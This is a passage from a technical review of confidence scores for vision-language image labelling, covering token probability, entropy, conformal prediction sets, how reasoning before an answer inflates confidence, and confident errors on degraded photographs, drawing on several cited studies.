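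None of the four models did the task well. Objects appear in 82% of the TrashCan images and 93% of the SeaClear images, and trash appears in 67% and 77%. Answering "object, trash" for every image would give an F1 of about 0.8, well above InstructBLIP's 0.67. Some of the errors may come from unclear categories, since a plastic bottle on the seabed could count as an object, as trash or as both. The comparison of confidence may not hold for models that can do the task, because all four models did worse than a fixed answer would.

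The scores have a problem too, because they include the category headings. LLaVA's figures suggest that this mattered. Its mean probability on TrashCan was 0.89 overall but 0.84 for both trash and objects. The figure for objects must cover either the tokens about objects or the images in which LLaVA named one. It can't be an average over all images that contain objects, because those make up 82% of the collection and even a score of 1 on the rest would bring the overall mean to only 0.87. In either case, LLaVA was less confident when it named objects or trash than it was elsewhere, perhaps when writing headings or "None".

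Yousaf and colleagues also write that token-level scores "correlate with performance" and can indicate mislabelled predictions. They computed the scores and the label quality for each image, but they don't report the correlation across images or an AUROC. The study therefore provides weak evidence on whether confidence helps in choosing between models, and it doesn't show whether low confidence identifies an individual model's errors.

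The breakdown by class comes closest to a comparison within a model. DeepSeek-VL2's mean probability was highest for objects, followed by trash, animals and vegetation, the same order as its F1 scores. But the mean fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 across these classes, while F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.14. LLaVA's mean probability was highest for animals, at 0.88, but its F1 for that class was 0.20. For objects, its mean was 0.85 and its F1 was 0.66.

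### How conformal prediction measures uncertainty

The study that points the other way measures uncertainty by conformal prediction, a method that gives each image a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A larger set means more uncertainty. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, used it to compare language models, and their account gives these steps:

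1. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, such as 10%.
2. Take n images with known labels. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. Sort the n results from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new image, compute 1 minus the probability of each permitted label. The set contains every label whose result is no larger than the cut-off.

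If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for "bus", 0.20 for "truck" and 0.10 for "van", the set contains "bus" and "truck". If it gives "bus" 0.95, the set contains only "bus". The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the sets contain the right label, as long as the new images come from the same source as the checked ones.

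Prediction sets rank the two invented models correctly. Model A is wrong on 40 of the 100 images, and on those it gives the right label a probability of 0.033. Reaching 90% coverage therefore requires a cut-off low enough to include labels with that probability. The set then contains all four labels when A is wrong, but only one when A is right, because the other three have probabilities of 0.017 each. The average is 2.2 labels per set for A, and the same calculation gives 1.6 for B.

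| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Mean score | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Mean entropy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Mean set size | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Model A looks better by mean score and entropy, but model B looks better by set size. Ye and colleagues explain that entropy can mislead because it stays the same when two labels, such as "bus" and "truck", swap probabilities, even though the swap can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The cut-off for a prediction set comes from checked answers, so a model that is often confidently wrong gets a looser cut-off and larger sets. According to *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), set size depends on how the score ranks the candidate labels. A model that usually ranks the right label first can have small sets even if its probabilities are modest.

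Set size can also help to find errors within one model. Ye and colleagues grouped the answers of InternLM-7B, a language model, to exam questions with six options. Averaged over two ways of building the sets, accuracy fell steadily as the sets grew:

| Labels in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 71% | 52% | 41% | 33% | 13% |

The 90% chance of containing the right answer applies to all sets together, so one-label sets may be right less often. Large sets nearly always contain the right answer, which raises the average. With the simple method described above, only 80% of InternLM-7B's one-label sets were right. A team that sends only the larger sets to reviewers may therefore let through more errors than it expects.

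### Eighteen models on multiple-choice questions

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, conclude that more certain vision-language models are more accurate. They applied conformal prediction to 18 models, which answered multiple-choice questions about images from six datasets covering school science, diagrams, mathematics, medicine and college-level subjects. The prompts told the models to reply with only the letter of an option. The researchers used half of each dataset to set the cut-offs, with a target error rate of 10%, and the other half to measure accuracy and the size of the prediction sets.

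Only 16 of the models gave access to token probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers asked for a stated likelihood for each option instead. Claude's accuracy in that test appears as 73% on all six datasets, although most other models found some of them far harder than others. That looks like a mistake in the table, so the evidence is better taken from the 16 models alone. These are the results for six of them, averaged over the datasets:

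| Model | Accuracy | Mean set size | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 3.7 | 0.612 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.2% | 3.9 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 55.5% | 4.1 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 43.0% | 4.3 | 1.380 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 4.6 | 0.181 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.4% | 4.9 | 1.278 |

Models with smaller sets are usually more accurate. Azad and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.75 between set size and accuracy, and across the overall averages of the 16 models it is −0.94. Among the 120 pairs of these models, the one with smaller sets was more accurate in 104 and less accurate in 6. The rounded set sizes were equal in the other 10.

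The sets came from three scoring rules. The printed formula for one of them, the margin between the two most probable options, gives every option of a question the same score, so it could not have produced the reported sets. But the result doesn't depend on that rule, because the correlation is −0.96 with the simple rule described above.

Entropy was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. The correlation was −0.60, and the lower-entropy model was more accurate in 85 of the 120 pairs, which is better than chance but not good enough for choosing a model. For example, Gemma 3 4B had less than a third of the entropy of InternVL3 8B but was 15 percentage points less accurate.

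Model families differ so much that raw entropy values can't be meaningfully compared across models. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard college-level questions with up to ten options, Llama 4 Scout had a mean entropy of 0.105 and got 34% right. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, InternVL3 8B had a higher entropy, 0.151, but got 90% right. Some of this gap may come from software, because Azad and colleagues ran some models themselves and used others through commercial interfaces, which can distort the entropy.

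Certainty predicted accuracy better among models from the same family. The 16 models include nine same-family pairs, such as the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In eight of these pairs, the more certain model, with lower entropy, was also more accurate. The exception was Gemma 3, whose 12-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the smallest version but slightly less certain.

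Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, found a similar pattern in language models given only text. Within a family, larger models were usually more accurate and less uncertain by four measures based largely on comparing repeated answers. A model can become more certain without its confidence matching its accuracy any better, so these results alone don't support the paper's interpretation that larger models are better calibrated.

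In the same study, mean token entropy separated Llama-3.2-3B's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59 on trivia questions and 0.51 on mathematics problems. So even if the larger model in a family is both more confident and more accurate, token entropy may not be useful for finding its mistakes.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how papers measure confidence. Set size depends on checked answers, so it partly measures accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time cannot reach 90% coverage with one label per set, however confident it is. A link between small sets and accuracy is therefore much less surprising than a link between high token probabilities and accuracy.

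Ye and colleagues used the same method and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They stressed that more accurate language models may be less certain, and *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, repeats this. But Ye and colleagues' numbers look much like those of Azad and colleagues. Across the 11 models in their main comparison, the correlation between average accuracy and average set size is −0.96, and only InternLM-7B is out of order. The exceptions they highlight come from single tasks, and some are tiny. In choosing replies for a dialogue, InternLM-7B was 19 points more accurate than MPT-7B, but its mean set size was only slightly larger, at 3.63 compared with 3.59.

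A more serious exception comes from their comparison of the base versions of Llama 2 with versions trained to follow instructions, using the same prompt. This training made the two smaller models more accurate but also enlarged their prediction sets, which indicates less confidence. Choosing the model with smaller prediction sets can therefore mean choosing the less accurate of two closely related models, even though this measure uses checked answers.

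The choice of measure can't explain everything. In the benchmark of 18 models, lower entropy also went with the better model more often than not, while on the underwater data, the worse models had larger margins and higher top-token probabilities. Chance could have played a part, since there were only four models underwater. In 111 (6%) of the 1,820 possible groups of four from the 16 models in the benchmark, the model with the lowest entropy was also the least accurate. Most of those groups include Gemma 3 4B. The model with the smallest sets was never the least accurate in its group. An unlucky choice of models is therefore possible, but it isn't the most likely explanation.

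In the benchmark, the two LLaVA-1.5 models were among the least certain of the 16 by entropy and among the least accurate, so it gives no sign that LLaVA models are generally overconfident. The underwater study used LLaVA-1.6, which could behave differently, but the change in answer format is at least as plausible an explanation for the difference between the studies. Each benchmark score covers one letter, while replies in the underwater study could run to 80 tokens, and some models may have written more predictable text than others.

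More confident models can also be more accurate when they write free text. Ye and colleagues had seven language models answer trivia questions, sampled 20 answers per question and built prediction sets from their perplexity. In 19 of the 21 pairs of models, the one with smaller sets, and so the more confident one, was more accurate. But the questions were factual with short answers, and the score again used checked answers. The coverage guarantee also failed because sometimes none of the 20 answers was right, and the share of sets containing a right answer fell to between 77% and 89%.

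The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the measure and the format, and having so few models makes an odd result more likely. No experiment has separated the effects of the measure and the format, but one would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask the four underwater models a yes-or-no question for each class, score only the "yes" or "no", and compare those scores with the scores for the long replies to the same photographs. If LLaVA were no longer the most confident model, the format would be the cause.

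### Choosing between two models

Mean token probability is a poor way to choose a labelling model, particularly when the candidates come from different model families. Prediction sets do better, but they require images with known labels, and anyone who has those can count each model's errors instead. Counting errors also avoids having to decide how to turn free text into a list of options.

Both models should label the same checked images, so that only images that one model labels correctly and the other labels wrongly affect the comparison. If model B alone is right on 40 of 300 images and model A alone on 20, B's accuracy is 6.7 percentage points higher. The 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 11.7 points, which is enough to prefer B but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

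A model that makes slightly more errors can still lead to a more accurate dataset if its confidence scores identify those errors more reliably, because people will correct the labels they review. Suppose model A makes 120 errors per 1,000 labels and model B makes 100. If people review the 200 labels with the lowest scores from each model and correct 80 errors from A but only 40 from B, the finished dataset has 40 errors with A and 60 with B. Comparing models this way requires a separate score threshold for each, chosen so that people review the same share of labels.

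## What happens when the model reasons before it answers

Many current vision-language models write out some reasoning before they give a label, either because they are prompted to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or because they were trained to do so. This reasoning usually contains or implies the label, which changes what the label's token probabilities measure.

Suppose a model is unsure whether a photograph shows a red panda or a raccoon. It writes, "The tail has rings and the face has a dark mask, so this is a raccoon," and then states its label. After that sentence, "raccoon" has a probability of 0.99. If the model had started with the reddish fur, it would have argued for a red panda and given that label 0.99 instead. The doubt about the animal hasn't gone away, but it now affects which reasoning the model writes, and the label simply follows. In symbols,

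p(label | image) = Σ p(reasoning | image) × p(label | image, reasoning)

The sum covers every reasoning text the model could have written. The label's token probabilities give only the last factor, and only for the text the model did write. For example, the model might have a 55% chance of writing reasoning that leads to "red panda" and a 45% chance of writing reasoning that leads to "raccoon", with a score of 0.99 for whichever label it reaches. The probability of "red panda" over all the texts would then be only about 0.55.

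### How much the score loses

Welch and colleagues measured this effect with four models: Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Each model answered the same questions with and without an instruction to think first. The questions came from OK-VQA, MMMU-Pro-Vision, MathVista, and a set of pet photographs where the task is to name the breed. The researchers also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason. All scores cover only the final answer.

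These are the results of mean token entropy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL:

| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | Prediction rejection ratio | Spearman correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | none | 79.3% | 0.735 | 0.431 | 0.81 |
| | prompted | 76.2% | 0.205 | 0.056 | 0.54 |
| | trained | 77.2% | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.51 |
| OK-VQA | none | 55.9% | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.73 |
| | prompted | 52.1% | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.60 |
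| | trained | 56.0% | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.53 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | none | 38.1% | 0.479 | 0.331 | 0.70 |
| | prompted | 46.0% | 0.376 | 0.251 | 0.65 |
| | trained | 56.6% | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.68 |
| MathVista | none | 63.6% | 0.413 | 0.262 | 0.66 |
| | prompted | 70.4% | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.59 |
| | trained | 80.3% | −0.056 | −0.084 | 0.44 |

The AUROC values are approximate and are derived from the other columns. Dividing the Spearman correlation by its highest possible value at the given error rate gives 2 × AUROC − 1.

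On pet breeds, the score's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.54, which is nearly useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 100 errors, checking the 200 least confident labels would find about 59 errors before the drop and about 24 after it, while checking 200 at random would find about 20. The score can fail even when the model is more accurate. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model made far fewer mistakes than the version that answered directly, but its entropy separated mistakes from correct answers slightly worse than chance.

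The other models behaved the same way. With prompted reasoning, the prediction rejection ratios of mean token entropy, sequence probability and perplexity each fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on pet breeds, the ratio for entropy fell from 0.683 to 0.016 even though accuracy rose from 82.2% to 86.4%.

The smaller loss on MMMU-Pro-Vision in the table is mostly particular to this model and this score. InternVL3's ratio for entropy on the same questions fell from 0.452 to 0.148. For the smaller Qwen3-VL, prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for sequence probability from 0.450 to 0.123. The answers are single letters, so both scores come from the same set of probabilities and should nearly agree. Rounding may cause the gap between them. If the software stores many of the letters' probabilities as exactly 1, those answers tie on sequence probability,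 but their entropy may still differ slightly.

Even short reasoning can spoil the score. On OK-VQA, the smaller Qwen3-VL wrote an average of 49 tokens of reasoning, about two sentences, so a prompt that asks for a brief explanation before the label could be enough.

Two details of the set-up could have distorted the comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking differs from the ordinary version in its training as well as its reasoning, so the results from prompting models to reason are the cleaner test. The Qwen and Gemma models also ran with a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text, which could lower the probability of a label that the reasoning has already mentioned. But InternVL3 ran without this setting, and its ratio for entropy on pet breeds still fell from 0.619 to 0.064.

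Calibration usually got worse too. The expected calibration error of sequence probability rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, for example from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3 on MathVista.

Reasoning can worsen a model's calibration even when its answer stays the same. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven language models on more than 15,000 exam questions without images. To check whether models were more confident after reasoning simply because they had switched to better answers, they compared the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so that its accuracy was identical. The calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option more when the option was wrong than when it was right.

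### Evidence that the reasoning gives the label away

Welch and colleagues' explanation, which they call "implicit answer conditioning", is that the reasoning fixes the answer before the model states it. To observe this, they cut off the smaller Qwen3-VL model's reasoning on MathVista at different points and computed the probability of its eventual answer at each one. The probability rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

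An equal rise in every score can't fully explain the worse ranking, though, because it would leave the order unchanged. The ranking gets worse only if the rise varies between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how explicit the conclusion is in the reasoning.

Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right, so the length of the reasoning probably doesn't cause the inflated confidence. This evidence is fairly weak because models write more about hard questions. It doesn't show how confidence would change if a model wrote more about the same question.

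Repetition had the opposite effect. The more often the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the higher that answer's probability, across all the datasets and models with prompted reasoning. The pattern also held among wrong answers alone, so it can't be explained solely by models repeating right answers more often.

For a more direct test, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA answers from the smaller Qwen3-VL that appeared word for word in its reasoning. They replaced every mention with a mask, kept the final answer as it was, and recomputed its token probabilities. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen reasoning tokens instead. These are the prediction rejection ratios:

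| Score | No reasoning | Reasoning | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| Perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |

Masking the answer in the reasoning brought sequence probability almost back to the level it had without reasoning. The model's answers were the same before and after masking, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery. This is good evidence that explicit mentions of the answer cause much of the loss on OK-VQA.

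Masking can't show how much of the loss comes from hints that don't name the answer. If the reasoning says "they ride it to put out fires", the answer "firetruck" is still easy to guess when every mention of it is hidden. On MathVista, where a calculation can reveal a number without stating it, masking raised the ratio for sequence probability only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking lowered the ratio to −0.032, so gaps in the text may also have damaged the reasoning.

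The control is also imperfect because randomly chosen tokens include many words such as "the" and "is", which carry less information than the name of an object. Masking equally informative words that aren't the answer would be a fairer comparison. A text full of masks is also unlike ordinary reasoning. The model may treat a mask as a blank to fill in from the image, which would make the test resemble a direct question.

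Asking a model to confirm its label in the same conversation is a poor check, because the new answer's probability will mostly reflect the model's tendency to repeat itself. In an extreme case, the researchers had the smaller Qwen3-VL reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista questions several times, with its earlier answers still in view. From the second round on, the answers' probabilities were close to 1.

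### Scoring the reasoning as well

If a model's uncertainty appears in its reasoning instead of its answer, a score that includes the reasoning might detect it. Raghu and Pandev (2026) tested this in *Don't Blink* with three reasoning-trained models: the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Each model answered 300 questions from MathVista, 300 from MMMU-Pro and 300 from HallusionBench, which uses altered images to provoke mistakes. The researchers computed mean token entropy over the answer alone and over the full response, including the reasoning.

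The table shows how much higher the average entropy was for wrong answers than for right ones, in standard deviations. A negative number means the wrong answers looked more certain.

| Model | Questions | Answer only | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | HallusionBench | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| | MathVista | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | HallusionBench | −0.03 | 1.01 |
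| | MathVista | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | −0.83 | 0.90 |
| | MathVista | −0.15 | 1.04 |
| | MMMU-Pro | −0.25 | 0.79 |

Entropy over the full response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations, but entropy over the answer alone was clearly higher in only three. For GLM on HallusionBench, answer entropy was lower for wrong answers, averaging 0.055 bits compared with 0.096 for right ones, so sending the least certain answers to reviewers would have favoured the correct ones.

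The full-response score's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 and averaged 0.72. That is close to the average for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's direct answers in the first table, although the questions and models differ. The figures also leave out responses that never finished. The smaller Qwen3-VL ran out of space or got stuck in a loop on 125 of the 300 MMMU-Pro questions, and a labelling team would have to send those to reviewers anyway.

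The earlier advice to score only the answer span is meant to exclude text such as headings, which has nothing to do with whether the label is right. Reasoning is different because it can contain real doubt, such as when the model chooses between two readings of a blurred sign, and a score over the full response may reflect that doubt. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the way uncertainty develops over the reasoning predicts whether language models answer mathematical and logical questions correctly.

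There is a risk, however, that the score mostly measures length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small language model attempt 500 mathematics problems 16 times each and scored every attempt by its lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. The score was compared only between attempts at the same problem:

| Ranking of attempts | Competition problems | School problems |
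|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Confidence after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

These are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, so the confidence score contained no detectable information beyond length. This is partly because the score uses the minimum of a running average, which has more chances to dip in a longer text. But average confidence over the whole attempt also fell to about chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length.

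The result may not carry over fully to image labels, because a review team compares labels for different images and can still use a score that only reflects how difficult an image is. Raghu and Pandev made that kind of comparison, but they don't report how full-response entropy performs against length alone. When they combined entropy with length and several other measures, higher entropy was associated with right answers for GLM and with wrong answers for the larger Qwen3-VL. This reversal suggests that entropy overlaps heavily with the other measures. Before relying on a full-response score, a team should check that it finds wrong labels better than a count of reasoning tokens does.

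Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026) also found in *VisConf* that confidence over the reasoning was a weak signal of correctness. They had Qwen2.5-VL-3B write 32 answers with reasoning for each question in three question sets. The quarter of answers with the highest average confidence was only 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the quarter with the lowest.

### Whether attention to the image helps

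Raghu and Pandev suspected that a model could reason fluently, with low entropy, after it had stopped using the image. Two people drew boxes around the parts of each image needed to answer the question, and the researchers measured the model's attention to those parts at seven points in its response. Between the first token of the reasoning and the last token of the answer, average attention to the boxed parts fell by 57% to 91%, depending on the model and the questions.

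Once a model has described an image in its reasoning, it may no longer need the image itself, so falling attention to the image isn't necessarily a fault. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested this by deleting all the visual tokens partway through the reasoning. On a set of visual logic puzzles, deleting them after 50 written tokens cut the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 50.9% to 34.4%, while deleting them after 200 cut it only to 49.1%. The 32-billion-parameter version still lost almost 6 points at 200 tokens. Some responses had already ended by then, so the deletion couldn't affect them.

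The text written before the deletion still carries some visual information in the model's internal vectors. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this information too in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They gave a 72-billion-parameter model the first half of its own reasoning as plain text, without the image. Its accuracy fell only from 43.1% to 40.9% on MathVista questions that it couldn't answer from the text alone. So by the time such a model states its label, the label depends mainly on what the model has already written. If it misread the image early on, a high probability at the end is weak evidence that the label is correct.

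Adding attention to the confidence score did not reliably help. Raghu and Pandev trained simple classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on another, in 18 combinations. Adding attention to full-response entropy raised the AUROC in only 4 of the 18 and lowered it by 0.06 on average for GLM.

The researchers then tried a more targeted rule. Among the answers they would have accepted based on entropy, they rejected the 5% with the least attention to the image, then accepted others to keep the share accepted at 90%. This lowered the error rate in 6 combinations, by up to 1.9 percentage points, and raised it in 12, by up to about the same amount. The rule helped on some of the MMMU-Pro questions and made results worse on MathVista. They argue that low attention is dangerous when a task requires looking at the image throughout, but harmless once the model has turned a diagram into equations.

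That is plausible, but each group of confident answers with little attention to the image contained only two to eight answers. The rule also requires knowing in advance what kind of task each question involves. Labelling breeds probably requires more attention to the image than solving equations does, but none of these experiments tested that kind of labelling.

Attention worked slightly better for choosing among several answers to one question. Usman and colleagues multiplied each answer's confidence by its share of attention to the image and gave higher-ranked answers more weight in a vote. Accuracy averaged 56.4% over three models, compared with 55.4% for a plain majority vote. How tightly the attention focuses on one part of the image seems to matter even less than the amount of attention. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found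 a correlation of about zero between this focus and correctness in three older models.

### Which score to use

The safest way to name what is in a photograph is to ask the model for the label alone and score that label. Mean entropy on direct answers had the highest prediction rejection ratio of any score Welch and colleagues tried on pet breeds with the smaller Qwen3-VL, with or without reasoning.

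Reasoning can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough errors. Suppose people review and correct the 200 least certain of 1,000 answers, and the scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier. The table's figures then give these numbers of remaining errors:

| | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds, prompted reasoning | about 100 | about 183 |
| MathVista, reasoning-trained model | about 253 | about 167 |

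On pet breeds, the useless score nearly doubles the number of remaining errors. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model does better despite its useless score, because it makes far fewer mistakes to begin with.

A team could also try to get both benefits by taking the label from a reasoned answer and then computing that label's probability in a separate run without the reasoning. Welch and colleagues computed this probability as a baseline but did not test how well it ranks reasoned labels. The team would need to test this score on checked labels, as it would any other score.

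If the task needs reasoning and the software returns probabilities for all of it, full-response entropy costs nothing extra. Otherwise, answer agreement is the best-supported option. These are its prediction rejection ratios for the smaller Qwen3-VL, with ten sampled answers per question:

| Questions | No reasoning | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
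| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Agreement between samples works with reasoning because each sample can follow a different line of thought, so it reflects uncertainty that a single label's probability misses. It did better than sequence probability in 15 of the 16 combinations with prompted reasoning. But agreement also got worse on pet breeds when the models reasoned, so it can't replace scoring a direct answer there.

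Sampling several reasoned answers takes considerable computation. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL wrote about 130 tokens per pet photograph and 1,400 per MathVista question, so ten samples take about 1,300 and 14,000 tokens, compared with two to four for a direct breed label. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not computation. Using fewer samples reduces the computation but ranks the answers somewhat less well. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is right and reading the probability of "yes" also takes less computation, but the results were erratic. For the reasoning-trained model, the ratio was 0.538 on pet breeds and 0.112 on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

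Agreement between samples is mostly a waste of computation when the model doesn't reason. Sequence probability did better than agreement in all 16 combinations without reasoning. Every sample comes from the same set of label probabilities, so ten samples only roughly estimate probabilities that the software can read exactly. A label with a probability of 0.98 appears in all ten samples 82% of the time, and one with 0.90 does so 35% of the time, so many labels end up tied at full agreement. However, Mann and colleagues found that agreement was the strongest predictor of correctness among the signals they took from the models' outputs, with a correlation of 0.43 over ten samples. Agreement may therefore be worth testing on direct answers when an interface gives no token probabilities, or when synonyms split a label's probability.

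## Wrong labels given with high confidence

A review threshold can't separate a wrong label from a correct one if both have the same score. If a model gives "bus" a score of 0.97 for a photograph of a bus and again for a photograph of a truck, people will review both labels or neither, wherever the threshold is. Recalibrating the score can't help, because the two labels will still have the same score.

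Wrong labels given with high confidence take many checks to find, even when the AUROC looks good. In the earlier example, half of the 100 errors scored like right labels. The AUROC was 0.75, but finding 90 of the errors took about 810 checks. In general, if a share s of the errors score like right labels, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2.

Some confident errors are unavoidable, because about 3 in 100 labels with a well-calibrated score of 0.97 are wrong. The problem is more serious when accuracy falls for a whole group of images but the scores stay high. LLaVA, for example, was overconfident on underwater photographs in general. Reasoning before the answer can cause this, but it also happens with short, direct answers.

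### Dark and damaged photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model chose the name of the dish in 100 food photographs from four options. Each photograph came in 19 versions, for a total of 1,900 answers per model: the original, and six kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The confidence score was the mean token probability of the answer, and the prompt also asked the model to state a confidence level.

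These are the results for Qwen2-VL, with the damage at its most severe level unless the table says otherwise:

| Version | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC of mean token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.95 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Shrunk and enlarged again | 0.92 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
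| Glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The model answered correctly on 99 of the 100 original photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 depends on a single error. It shows only that this wrong answer scored lower than about 91 of the 99 right ones. The 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 comes from resampling the same 100 answers, so it can't show how a different error would have scored.

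The rows with more errors are better evidence. Under strong glare, the model made 13 errors and the AUROC was 0.91 (interval 0.80 to 0.98). All the rows use the same 100 photographs, so some of the errors may be the same mistake repeated. Still, the score seems to work well on this task as long as the model can recognise most of the dishes.

Ferdous simulated severe low light by cutting brightness to 15% and adding noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about the same as guessing among four options, but its mean token probability fell by only 0.057. The calibration error of 0.606 implies that the mean was still about 0.8. The AUROC was 0.62, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.75, so token probability may have been no better than chance at telling right labels from wrong ones. SmolVLM failed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 0.97 to 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.54.

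Averaging token probabilities over a long dish name may hide some of the model's uncertainty, so the first token's probability may have fallen further than the average.

Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, with a temperature of 0.5 fitted on undamaged photographs. It cut the calibration error on such photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. The test seems to concern stated confidence instead of token probability, because 0.650 is the value reported for stated confidence.

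Temperature scaling failed because the model was underconfident on clear photographs. Its stated confidence there was about 0.90, but 99% of its answers were right, so the best temperature was one that raised its confidence. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which turns 0.90 into 0.99. In the dark, it turns 0.87 into 0.98, although only 22% of the answers are right. Qwen2-VL's mean token probability also seems to have been lower than its accuracy on clear photographs, so scaling it this way would probably have made its calibration in the dark worse too.

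Even a few such images can account for most of the errors in a collection. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs are clear and 50 are very dark, and the model has the accuracy that Qwen2-VL had on each kind. It would make about 10 errors on the clear photographs and 39 on the dark ones. Overall accuracy would be 95%, which doesn't show that most of the dark photographs are mislabeled, and a random check of 300 labels would include only about 15 of them. Measuring brightness and reviewing all 50 dark photographs would find 39 of the 49 errors. Ferdous recommends checking image quality in this way before running the model, instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

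The study covers only small models, one type of photograph and artificial damage. The models also had to choose a dish, so they could not answer that the picture was too dark.

### Which disturbances raise the scores

Scores can reflect poor image quality when models can give longer answers. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs and open-ended questions from VizWiz. It includes 150 clear cases, 150 with a poor image, 150 with an unclear question and 122 mismatches, most of which have a question that could refer to several things in the image.

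The table shows the AUROC of mean token entropy for separating each kind of problem case from the clear cases, rather than wrong answers from right ones. The last column uses answer length in words instead of entropy.

| Model | Poor image | Unclear question | Mismatch | Poor image, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
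| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

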